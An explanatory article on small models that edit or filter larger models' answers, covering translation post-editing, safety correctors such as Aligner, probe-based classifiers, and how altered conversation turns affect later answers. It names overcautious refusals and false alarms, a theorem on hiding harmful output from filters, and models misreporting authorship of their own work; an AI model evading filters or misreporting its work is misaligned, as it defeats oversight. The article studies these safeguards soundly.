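*LangMark* (2025) contains 206,983 marketing sentences and phrases in English, each with a machine translation and a professional's corrected version, in seven languages. The translation system was tailored to the company whose texts it translated, so its output was a strong baseline. Eight general-purpose models edited a sample of that output, with 20 similar examples in each prompt. GPT-4o improved on the unedited translations in six languages, three models did so in four, and the other four did so in one or none.

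These editors are large models from 2024, so their size wasn't the main problem. GPT-4o's edits raised the score by 3.7 points in Japanese, where the unedited translations scored 70.2 out of 100. In Portuguese, where the unedited translations scored 89.4, every model made them worse.

The cautious editors did best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the translations that needed work than GPT-4o did, but it also changed many that were already fine, and its final scores were lower. The scoring favours caution to some extent, because an editor that fixes a real error gets little credit if its wording differs from the professional's.

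One remedy is a gate that checks only whether a translation needs any change. *Confident but Wrong* used its first prompt this way, testing GPT-5.2 on 200 literary sentences that Google Translate had translated into Sinhala. Professionals had changed 146 of the sentences and left 54 alone. GPT-5.2 marked 144 of the 146 for editing, but also 48 of the 54, so the gate filtered out only 8 of the 200 sentences.

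Translation edit rate (TER) measures how much a text must change to match the professional's version, so lower is better. The unedited translations had a TER of 28.8, and GPT-5.2's gate-and-edit system raised it to 36.8. Some of its edits may have been good alternatives that TER penalises. But the professionals were allowed to make purely stylistic changes, so the 54 sentences they left alone were presumably fine. GPT-5.2 flagged 48 of those for editing.

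The same study trained small models to do the editing. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made good literary translations slightly worse, raising the TER from 25.0 to 25.9, but improved much poorer translations, lowering it from 59.2 to 56.9. This fits the break-even rule, but starting quality isn't the whole explanation, because the model also lowered the TER from 22.9 to 22.2 on English–Marathi translations that were about as good as the literary ones. The paper's explanation is that the literary training data contained inconsistent corrections, so there was no clear rule to learn.

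The model's confidence did not help in choosing edits. On the literary texts, it gave an average probability of 0.81 to the words it was right to change and 0.80 to those it should have left alone, and unnecessary changes outnumbered correct ones by more than four to one. A penalty on every departure from the original translation worked better than any method that relied on the model's confidence. On the poor translations, the penalty lowered the TER further, to 55.2.

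Gates sometimes work. Zhang trained some to predict, from a model's first answer, whether a revision would help. On yes/no reading questions, revising every answer lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. But on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising only those its gate selected left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory.

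A small model can learn to remove a larger model's unneeded grammar corrections while keeping most of the good ones. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) deliberately encouraged GPT-3.5 to over-correct by telling it to find as many errors as it could. Only 51.9% of its edits matched those of human annotators. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model to repair the result, which raised the share of matching edits to 78.0%. The system still found 67.8% of the annotators' corrections, down slightly from 69.4%.

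The small model received both the original sentence and GPT-3.5's version, so it could restore anything that GPT-3.5 had changed unnecessarily. Half of its training targets were the annotators' full corrections. The other half kept only the GPT-3.5 edits that the annotators agreed with and restored the original wording everywhere else, which taught the model to undo bad edits without adding edits of its own.

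Larger models did worse at this repair job. When Park and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo, with the changes marked as hints, both made additional edits and lowered the overall score, so the training seems to have mattered more than general ability. As with LMCor, the larger model's contribution was modest. The full system scored 75.7 on a measure that combines both shares, while the best earlier specialist, which worked without a larger model, scored 74.4. On a second test set, the best specialist led 67.8 to 65.1.

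### Why better models are harder to correct

As the larger model improves, the smaller model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break. The table shows the largest share of right answers that an editor can break without lowering overall accuracy, if it fixes half of the wrong ones.

| Larger model's error rate | Highest break rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
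| 1% | 0.5% |

The fix rate probably falls too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. It proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to repair. The comparison covers only three models, but it fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and an editor fixes only a quarter of its mistakes, the editor lowers overall accuracy if it breaks more than about one correct answer in 400.

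An editor could concentrate on difficult questions, where even a strong model makes many mistakes, but Zhou and colleagues found that checkers are also more likely to reject correct answers to these questions, which would raise the break rate. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as running the code or looking up the date in a calendar, avoid this problem and work equally well whichever model wrote the answer.

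## Does a small rewriter or filter make the answers safer?

A pipeline meant to make answers safer has to rely on a model to recognise harmful content, because there is no check for harm as simple as running code or looking up a date to find a factual mistake. If the pipeline also rewrites answers, the model has to remove the harmful content without spoiling the rest.

A local rewriter can protect people from answers they don't want, such as abuse or reckless medical advice. It can't keep dangerous instructions from someone who is looking for them, because that person can turn it off. A school or company that runs the rewriter for its users has more control, and so does the AI company that runs the larger model.

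### Learning to copy, then to correct

Most of the work on this question starts from Aligner, a 2024 corrector trained on triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Ji and colleagues built 50,000 triples from about 27,000 questions. Open models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 wrote the original answers. GPT-4, the largest Llama 2 model and human annotators then revised the answers to meet written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving unchanged any that already did.

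Training adjusts the corrector's weights, φ, to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,z)}\big[\log P_\phi(z \mid y, x)\big]$$

P_φ(z | y, x) is the corrector's probability of producing the corrected answer, given the question and the original answer, and E is the average over all the triples. A correction with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on corrections the model is unlikely to write.

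The real aim is to make the whole pipeline likely to produce z. The pipeline formula adds up a term for every answer the larger model might write, but the training data contains only one of those answers. Since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as that single term, and therefore

$$-\log P_{\text{pipeline}}(z \mid x) \;\le\; -\log P_\phi(z \mid y, x) \;-\; \log P_{\text{larger}}(y \mid x)$$

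The last term doesn't depend on φ, so the developer can ignore it during training. Reducing the loss lowers an upper limit on the pipeline's own loss and doesn't require the larger model's weights.

The training has two stages. In the first, the "corrected" answer is a copy of the original, so the model learns to return its input. In the second, the model trains on real corrections and only has to learn the differences, because it can already copy. The copying stage improved the final results, although Ji and colleagues found it difficult to determine how many copied examples worked best.

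Ji and colleagues found a pattern in the trained corrector's internal calculations that controls how much it changes an answer. As they strengthened the pattern, the output went from near copies to heavy rewrites, and the amount of change increased almost linearly. A developer could in principle use this to adjust how much the corrector rewrites.

A single corrector worked with 11 other models without retraining, though several of them were no larger than the corrector. Its 7-billion-parameter version raised harmlessness by 23.8% on average and helped most where the original model had little safety training. Alpaca 7B, one such model, gained 47.0% on one test and 70.7% on another, while the safety-trained Llama 2 70B gained only 2.4% and 4.1%.

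The results for GPT-4 don't follow this pattern:

| Corrector's parameters | Harmlessness, BeaverTails test | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA test | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +28.6% | +29.2% | −0.5 |
| 7 billion | +25.8% | +28.0% | −1.2 |
| 13 billion | +25.1% | +20.1% | −0.2 |

These gains are large for a model that already had safety training. Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4's refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the corrector improved them by adding information. Some of the harmlessness gain therefore came from replacing refusals with fuller answers, and it doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-4's answers had been dangerous.

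All three correctors made GPT-4's answers slightly less truthful. The losses are small enough to be due to chance, but they also fit the break-even rule, since a strong model has few mistakes to fix. Alpaca's truthfulness rose by 10 to 17 points.

The paper gives two figures for the 7-billion-parameter corrector's average gain in helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the body. The higher figure matches the average of the empathy and reasoning tests, and the lower one matches the average for helpfulness on the two safety tests. The lower figure is more relevant to safety, but that average includes some losses. On HarmfulQA, for example, the corrector made Llama 2 70B 6.6% less helpful.

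An alternative is to ask the larger model to criticise and revise its own answer, but neither this nor using a corrector was consistently better. With GPT-4, self-revision raised harmlessness by 15.3% and helpfulness by 26.6%, while the 7-billion-parameter corrector raised them by 26.9% and 17.5%. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a different self-revision prompt raised harmlessness by 27.4%, compared with 19.5% for the corrector.

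The models in these tests, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, date from 2023 or earlier. Current assistants have had much more safety training, so a corrector like this would probably improve their answers less.

### How many harmless answers does it change?

A corrector can catch almost every harmful answer by rewriting almost everything. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested three correctors at IBM: Aligner and the "ethical aligner" from a 2024 project by Ngweta and colleagues, each with 7 billion parameters, and a 2-billion-parameter Granite model trained by IBM.

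The table shows results for answers to XSTest, a set of questions designed to reveal exaggerated caution. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Corrector | Harmful answers caught | Flagged answers that were harmful | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical aligner, 7 billion | 98.7% | 17.5% | about 99% |
| Aligner, 7 billion | 89.7% | 46.1% | about 22% |
| Granite corrector, 2 billion | 78.2% | 91.0% | about 1.7% |

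The comparison is a little unfair to the first two correctors. They don't label answers as harmful or harmless, so IBM's team counted an answer as flagged if the corrector's version shared too little wording with the original. The Granite corrector does label each answer, and rewrites only those it labels harmful. Aligner was also trained to make answers more helpful, so some of its apparent false alarms may be improvements.

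Its false-alarm rate takes a few steps to work out. Its overall accuracy was 94.8%, which is consistent with the other two percentages only if about 17.6% of the test answers were harmful. Out of every 1,000 answers, then, 176 were harmful and 824 were harmless. The corrector caught 78.2% of the harmful ones, or about 138. Those made up 91.0% of everything it flagged, so it must also have flagged about 14 harmless answers. As a formula, with h for the share of harmful answers:

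$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\frac{h}{1-h} = 0.782\times\frac{0.090}{0.910}\times\frac{0.176}{0.824}\approx 0.0165$$

Recall is the share of harmful answers that the corrector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

Harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use than in a safety test. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. The Granite corrector would catch 78 of the harmful answers, but it would also rewrite about 1,650 harmless ones, or 21 for every harmful one it caught. Its precision would fall from 91% to less than 5%, only because harmful answers are rarer. Aligner would catch 90 harmful answers and substantially change about 22,000 harmless ones.

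The 1.7% false-alarm rate is also the Granite corrector's best result. The same calculation gives about 8% on BeaverTails, a set of answers to provocative questions, and about 24% on a similar set called SafeRLHF. Everyday answers about recipes or spreadsheets should be easier to recognise as harmless, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower than any of these. IBM's detection tests didn't include such answers.

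A false alarm may do no damage if the rewrite is as good as the original. But whenever the corrector rewrites an answer that was fine, it may drop a qualification or invent a sentence.

#### Were the corrected answers better?

Azmat and colleagues had two panels of AI judges compare each corrected answer with the original. On every test set, the Granite corrector's versions won an average of at least 98% of the comparisons in one panel and at least 92% in the other.

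We can't infer much from these win rates about assistants like ChatGPT or Claude. The original answers came from *base models*, which have had no post-training and often don't answer a question properly, so their answers were easy to beat. The Granite corrector also changed only the answers it flagged, and its win rates seem to cover only those.

The judges didn't agree much with each other either. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.28 for one panel and 0.43 for the other. Alpha can be low even when judges mostly agree if nearly every verdict is the same, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. Even so, 0.28 is too low to support fine distinctions between correctors.

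Another test better measures how much harm remained. IBM's team sent 313 forbidden requests to three base models and scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible). The last column shows the score for each model's post-trained version without a corrector.

| Model | No corrector | Aligner | Ethical aligner | Granite corrector | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.055 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.020 |
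| Mistral 7B | 0.390 | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.142 | 0.665 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.212 | 0.025 |

Every corrector made every base model safer. The Granite corrector raised the fewest false alarms but also left the most harm in the answers. For Llama and Granite, post-training the model worked better than any corrector. Mistral's post-trained version complied more readily than its base model, so it would have benefited most from a corrector.

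### One adapter for each kind of harm

A corrector that looks for every kind of harm may be too blunt, so some developers have divided the work among several correctors. The ethical aligner was originally part of one such set, in which a small classifier decides which kind of correction an answer needs and activates the matching corrector.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), another IBM project, uses a single model with six adapters: one each for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm. A router checks the answer and either passes it unchanged or selects one of the adapters. After adding or removing an adapter, a developer needs to retrain only the router.

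The design is fast because the adapters can reuse the larger model's work. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes how the model processes text from the first token, so the model must reprocess the entire conversation whenever a different adapter takes over. Campbell and colleagues use a variant that takes effect only after a trigger phrase, so the processing done before the phrase stays valid and the model can start correcting almost at once. On a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, the wait for the first word stayed constant over a five-turn conversation, while with ordinary adapters it grew.

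That advantage disappears if the text comes from ChatGPT or Claude. The adapters can reuse calculations only from the model they belong to, and a user can't access a commercial assistant's calculations. A local version could still correct the text, but it would have to process everything from the beginning.

The router was good at identifying the kind of harm. Its 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions both scored above 80% on all three test sets, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. The 2-billion version matched or beat a prompted Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. However, an average F1 score across categories doesn't measure how often the router would send an ordinary answer to an adapter by mistake.

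There is less evidence that the adapters improve the corrections. When two AI judges compared the corrected answers with the harmful originals, Granite models without an adapter did about as well as those with one. The system also handles only one kind of harm per answer, so a reply that is both violent and bigoted is corrected for only one of the two.

The training data may lead the adapters to replace more of an answer than necessary. For two of the test sets, Campbell and colleagues paired a harmful answer with a separate safe answer to the same question, which needn't keep any of the original wording. Training on such pairs teaches a model to write an acceptable answer but does little to teach it to preserve the harmless parts of the original. Aligner's annotators, by contrast, revised the original answer.

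### Blocking instead of rewriting

A filter avoids this problem because it doesn't write anything. The best-documented recent example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, named after the written rules, or "constitution", used to generate their training data. They screen for content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. The new version increases computation by about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals could be even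 lower.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A *probe*, which is a very simple classifier, reads the larger model's internal calculations as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 20,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines both scores:

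$$\text{score} = 0.55\times\text{probe} + 0.45\times\text{classifier}$$

The first stage can be oversensitive because a flag only triggers a closer check. The probe also averages its readings over neighbouring tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to stop a harmless answer.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that judging an answer together with its question works better than judging the two separately. This matters for local filters too, since an answer that looks harmless by itself can mean something different when read with its question. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system and found one serious weakness.

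At a rate of 0.05%, the filter would stop about 50 answers in 100,000, while the Granite corrector would rewrite 1,650 harmless answers. But the filter checks only for weapons, which few ordinary conversations come near, while the Granite corrector checks for harm of any kind. The comparison shows that a filter with a narrow target and access to the larger model's internals can use little compute and rarely interrupt ordinary conversations, but not that blocking is inherently more accurate than rewriting.

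A user's laptop can't run the probe on a remote assistant because the company doesn't share the assistant's internal calculations. But the laptop could use the same two-stage approach, with a fast classifier checking every answer and a slower rewriter handling only the answers the classifier flags.

#### When the filter is deliberately cautious

The refusal rate depends heavily on how much risk a company will accept. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company preferred many false alarms to helping someone make a biological weapon.

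The system sent flagged questions to a less capable Claude model, which is a third option besides blocking and rewriting. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch. That leaves up to one session in 20 with a switch, including switches for other reasons, such as cybersecurity.

Switching to a weaker model seems to reduce quality somewhat. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards sent to Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the weaker model may not account for the whole gap.

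In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms on cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5 has.

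Blocking an answer makes more sense than rewriting it when a partial failure would be disastrous. A rewriter might remove nine steps from a set of dangerous instructions and leave the tenth, or make the remaining text clearer. Rewriting is better suited to milder problems, such as an insult in an otherwise useful answer, where blocking would also remove the useful parts. Readers may never notice an unnecessary rewrite, whereas they can see when a harmless question has been refused and rephrase it.

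### Is there harm that no outside filter can recognise?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some harmful output is beyond the reach of every efficient external filter. The proof starts with any language model M that produces only harmless text. It shows that there is another model, M′, and a measure of harm, H′, such that H′ rates outputs of M′ as harmful, yet every efficient filter F satisfies

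$$\Pr[F \text{ flags an output of } M'] \;\approx\; \Pr[F \text{ flags an output of } M]$$

The filter reads both the question and the answer and may use more computing power than the model. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The equation means the filter's catch rate and false-alarm rate are almost the same. A filter that caught 99% of harmful outputs would also flag about 99% of harmless ones. The ethical aligner had roughly those rates on IBM's test, but simply because it changed nearly every output.

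The theorem assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long calculation to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have several candidates, but nobody has proved any of them secure. The theorem also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult H′ while working, although both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless text.

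In the proof, M′ outputs text that hides harmful content inside such a puzzle. The text looks exactly like something M might have written, and no efficient filter can solve the puzzle in time. H′ rates the text by the hidden content.

Ball and colleagues chose both M′ and H′ to make the proof work, so the theorem doesn't imply that any existing assistant behaves like M′. A problem that is impossible in the worst case can still be easy in nearly every case that comes up. Spam filters, for example, are useful even though someone could write a message that gets past them. Ball and colleagues also point out that filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as with a direct threat.

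The definition of harm is also strange. The puzzle takes so long to solve that no reader could solve it either, so a person would see only an ordinary, harmless text. That text counts as harmful only because H′ rates the hidden content. This makes the result hard to apply to an assistant answering a reader. It fits better with output whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

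They concede that the model in a related theorem, about filtering questions instead of answers, may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. People had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how likely such output is.

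Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make AI safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. The first claim is right if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. Their theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches most of the harm in the answers people receive. It also doesn't cover filters that have access to the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does.

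It also doesn't directly cover a rewriter that rewords every answer, because such a rewriter doesn't need to tell harmful text from harmless text. The paper has a result about filters that are allowed to edit, but it concerns edits to the question and depends on hidden marks that survive the editing.

### Rewriters that remove warnings and refusals

A rewriter designed for style could unintentionally make answers less safe. Warnings often come with the stock phrases it is supposed to remove. The sentence "It's important to note that this medicine can make you drowsy" keeps its meaning without the first five words, but a small model may delete all of it. It may also turn a firm instruction into a suggestion, as in the Larkfield example.

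If the pipeline includes the user's question, a small chat model asked to rewrite a refusal may answer the question instead. Such models sometimes answer questions in dictated text, and a refusal gives them very little text to rewrite. The reader would then get an answer that the larger model had declined to give, from a model that knows less and may have weaker safety training. The add-on claudish-to-english skips very short messages, so it should leave most brief refusals unchanged.

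No one seems to have published a count of how many warnings or refusals a style rewriter removes from an assistant's answers. Chakravorty tested rewriters mainly on scientific paragraphs, and chartreuse-verte's prose rewriters are for fiction, so neither project would have involved many warnings or refusals.

The closest evidence comes from safety correctors. In the GPT-4 results, Aligner turned some refusals into fuller answers, which Ji and colleagues treat as an improvement. They may well be right, because models of that period refused many harmless questions. Ji and colleagues also report that Aligner made Llama 2 70B's overcautious answers more helpful while keeping its harmlessness score steady. But an average score can't show whether a few of the refusals were justified.

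One test set in IBM's comparison mixes refusals with answers that comply. The results imply that Aligner substantially reworded 30 to 37% of the refusals, and that the ethical aligner reworded at least 98%. Aligner's figure is a range because it's unclear which of the two groups the paper's percentages treat as the target. A reworded refusal may still be a refusal, and the paper doesn't count how many were.

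Unlike these correctors, a style rewriter usually hasn't learned from examples of safe answers, and its training may weaken whatever caution the small model had. Campbell and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this problem by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A popular small model can also have little caution to begin with, as shown by Mistral's score of 0.665 on IBM's forbidden requests.

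A rewriter could also add harmful content. An unsupported claim in an answer about medicine or electrical work, such as a made-up dose, could be dangerous even if the model has no tendency to write anything offensive. There doesn't seem to be a published rate for harmful additions either.

Developers can reduce these risks without a better model. Software can pass recognisable refusals through unchanged and protect warning sentences the way it protects numbers and quotations. A sentence-by-sentence NLI check should catch many of the warnings that the rewriter drops.

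An AI company's filter checks the output on the company's servers, before a local rewriter changes it, so it can't catch anything the rewriter adds or restore a warning the rewriter removes. A local filter has to run after the rewriter to check the text the reader will see.

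## Does the rewriting step change how the larger model behaves?

If someone asks only one question, the rewriter doesn't affect how the larger model behaves, because the larger model finishes its answer before the rewriter edits it.

The rewriter also can't undo anything the larger model has already done. Suppose a programming agent deletes a folder and reports, "I deleted all backups from before March." A rewriter might change this to "I tidied up some old files", and a filter might hide the message, but the backups are gone either way. The same is true of sent emails and any other *tool calls*, which are requests a model makes to have software act for it.

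The rewriter can influence the larger model only if the larger model receives rewritten text or information about the rewriter. The rewritten text shown to the user may be added to the conversation history, or software may correct an answer while the larger model is still writing it. A prompt may also tell the larger model about the rewriter. A company may train the larger model on rewritten text, which is the only one of these methods that changes the model's weights.

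### Two versions of the same conversation

With the user's second message, the software can send back either version of the first answer. Let x₁ be the first question, y₁ the raw output, z₁ the displayed text and u₂ the user's second message. The larger model then writes its second answer, y₂, with probability

$$P_{\text{larger}}(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, u_2) \quad \text{if the software keeps the raw output}$$

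$$P_{\text{larger}}(y_2 \mid x_1, z_1, u_2) \quad \text{if the software keeps the displayed text}$$

If the software keeps the displayed text in the conversation history, the larger model's later input contains only the rewritten version of its first answer, without anything the rewriter dropped. Keeping the raw output avoids this, but the rewriter still affects the larger model indirectly, because the user writes the second message, u₂, in response to z₁.

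In the Larkfield example, the rewriter added the sentence "You can always move the money later" and changed "within twelve months" to "soon". The table shows what might happen next.

| The user's next message | If the history has the raw output | If the history has the displayed text |
|---|---|---|
| "You said I can always move the money later, so I'll put in all £8,000. OK?" | The larger model finds no such sentence. It can point to the leaflet's warning about suspended withdrawals, but it may also accept the misquotation. | The sentence appears as the larger model's own advice, and the next answer may build on it. |
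| "How soon is 'soon'?" | The larger model can give its original limit of twelve months. | The history has no limit, so the larger model has to come up with a new one, perhaps six months. |
| "Put that in an email to my sister." | The email may say "4.2% after fees" and "far from certain", which the user has never seen. | The email probably says "about 4%" and "should beat a savings account". |

If the history contains the raw output, the most accurate reply to the first message is "I didn't say that, and withdrawals may be suspended for up to 30 days." But the user can scroll up and find the sentence, so the assistant looks dishonest even though it is telling the truth. If the history contains the displayed text, the conversation is consistent, but the next answer relies on an unsupported sentence, and the rewriter will then rewrite that answer too.

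A developer could instead keep the raw output and add a note containing the version the user saw. The larger model could then explain differences between the two, but each answer would take about twice as much space in the history. Showing both versions on screen, as claudish-to-english does by default, at least lets users who quote the rewrite see which original text it came from.

Users of a chat website usually can't choose which version goes in the conversation history, because the company stores it. A rewriter in the browser changes the page, but the company's record keeps the raw output. Developers who send the history themselves can include either the raw or the rewritten version.

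### How altered turns affect later answers

Putting words a model never wrote into its earlier answers can change its later ones. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted a fake earlier answer defending the opposite choice and had the user ask for a final answer.

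Claude Opus 4.5 went along with the fake answer in about two-thirds of cases, a share calculated from the paper's figures. In 28%, it returned to its usual choice but still said the fake answer was its own when asked. In about 5%, it returned to its usual choice and recognised that the fake answer was not its own.

These were trivial preferences, and few rewriters would reverse an answer completely. A model may also be less likely to change its answer on a question of fact. Still, the result makes it plausible that the larger model would build on "You can always move the money later" if that sentence appeared in its own earlier turn.

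A rewrite that keeps the meaning may still have an effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next token as they read different texts. Their measure is *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here p_v is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

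Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and four other chat models answered the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's, even though all the answers appeared in the assistant's turn. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. A gap of 0.1 is equivalent to choosing from about 11% more equally likely tokens, and a gap of 0.4 to about 49% more.

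Llama's entropy also depended on the style of the text. It was lowest when Llama read text it had written in its ordinary assistant style. It was higher when Llama had been prompted to write as a pirate and then to continue as a scientist, even though it had written the earlier text itself. A rewriter that changes the larger model's style could therefore make that model's predictions less certain, even if it preserves every claim.

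Part of the explanation seems to be surprise at individual words. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that when they added a word to a text, the model's entropy changed roughly as follows:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

S is the *surprise* of the added word, which is −log of the probability the model gave it. A word that is more surprising than expected (S > H) raises the entropy of the next prediction. In a chat, β is strongly negative, so the model becomes more certain as long as the words are about as surprising as expected. A rewriter replaces some of those words with ones to which the larger model gave a lower probability.

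These figures measure how certain the model is while it reads a text, not the quality or style of its next answer. The tests also used simple prompts and models much less capable than the best current ones. Even if the effect is real, users might not notice any difference.

The style of later answers could also drift, though neither study measured this. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so after several plainly rewritten turns, the larger model might start to write plainly itself. That would suit a user who wants plain text and leave the rewriter with less to change, but the larger model could also copy the rewriter's recurring faults.

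### Do models notice that their turns have changed?

Some models can tell that their earlier text has been altered when asked, but they rarely mention it otherwise. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted part of its earlier text, it recognised 9 to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were inserted. It never flagged its own text. The lowest figure seems to be for earlier turns, the part a rewriter would alter. With more explicit prompting, Claude recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

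Models recognise foreign text and depart from it in response to different cues. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models recognised it as foreign much more often, but they weren't consistently less likely to follow it. The odds of a model departing from the reasoning were 6.5 to 32 times higher when it opposed the model's usual choice.

Models are therefore better at recognising the changes a style rewriter makes, and more likely to resist a rewrite that reverses a recommendation. They may neither recognise nor resist a small loss of content, such as "within twelve months" becoming "soon".

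A further test used 2,772 items based on public conversations, in which some assistant turns were original and others were replacements from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling them apart. Its score of 0.80 means that, given one turn of each kind, it would rate the replacement as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the user only asked the models to continue, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so without being asked. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned an earlier turn in which the assistant had boasted about committing fraud.

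A model's denial that it wrote something isn't reliable evidence either. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work that had succeeded.

Formatting also gave models clues. The testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5's output included them as a reason for its verdict. A placeholder such as NUM1 that a rewriter leaves in the text might similarly reveal the rewriting.

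### Correcting the answer as it is written

In *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the Aligner corrector, the larger model writes one sentence at a time, and a small model either copies or rewrites it. The larger model then continues from the question and all the corrected sentences so far. The process stops when the small model returns nothing or the answer reaches a maximum length.

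If z_k is the corrected version of sentence k, and z_{<k} stands for the corrected sentences before it, then

$$P(z \mid x) = \prod_{k}\;\sum_{y_k} P_{\text{rewriter}}(z_k \mid y_k, x, z_{<k})\;P_{\text{larger}}(y_k \mid x, z_{<k})$$

The larger model's factor now contains z_{<k}, so changing the small model would change the sentences the larger model writes. If the larger model used tools partway through an answer, the small model could also change the larger model's actions.

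Lou and colleagues trained the small model on examples in which large models had improved the last sentence of an unfinished answer. A version with 2 billion parameters then corrected the output of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with Llama 2's uncorrected ones, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answers won minus the percentage they lost.

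| Correction round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +46.9 | −30.6 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 6 | +51.0 | −12.0 |
| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |
| Original Aligner, correcting the finished answer | +21.3 | +7.2 |

The gains reported in the abstract, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, are from round 7. In six of the seven earlier rounds, the corrected answers were judged more harmful than the uncorrected ones. By round 10, the gain in helpfulness was less than half the original Aligner's. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings in the scores to an unstable evaluation method, and the later fall in helpfulness to answers becoming too long. The method may well help, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the round at which it stops.

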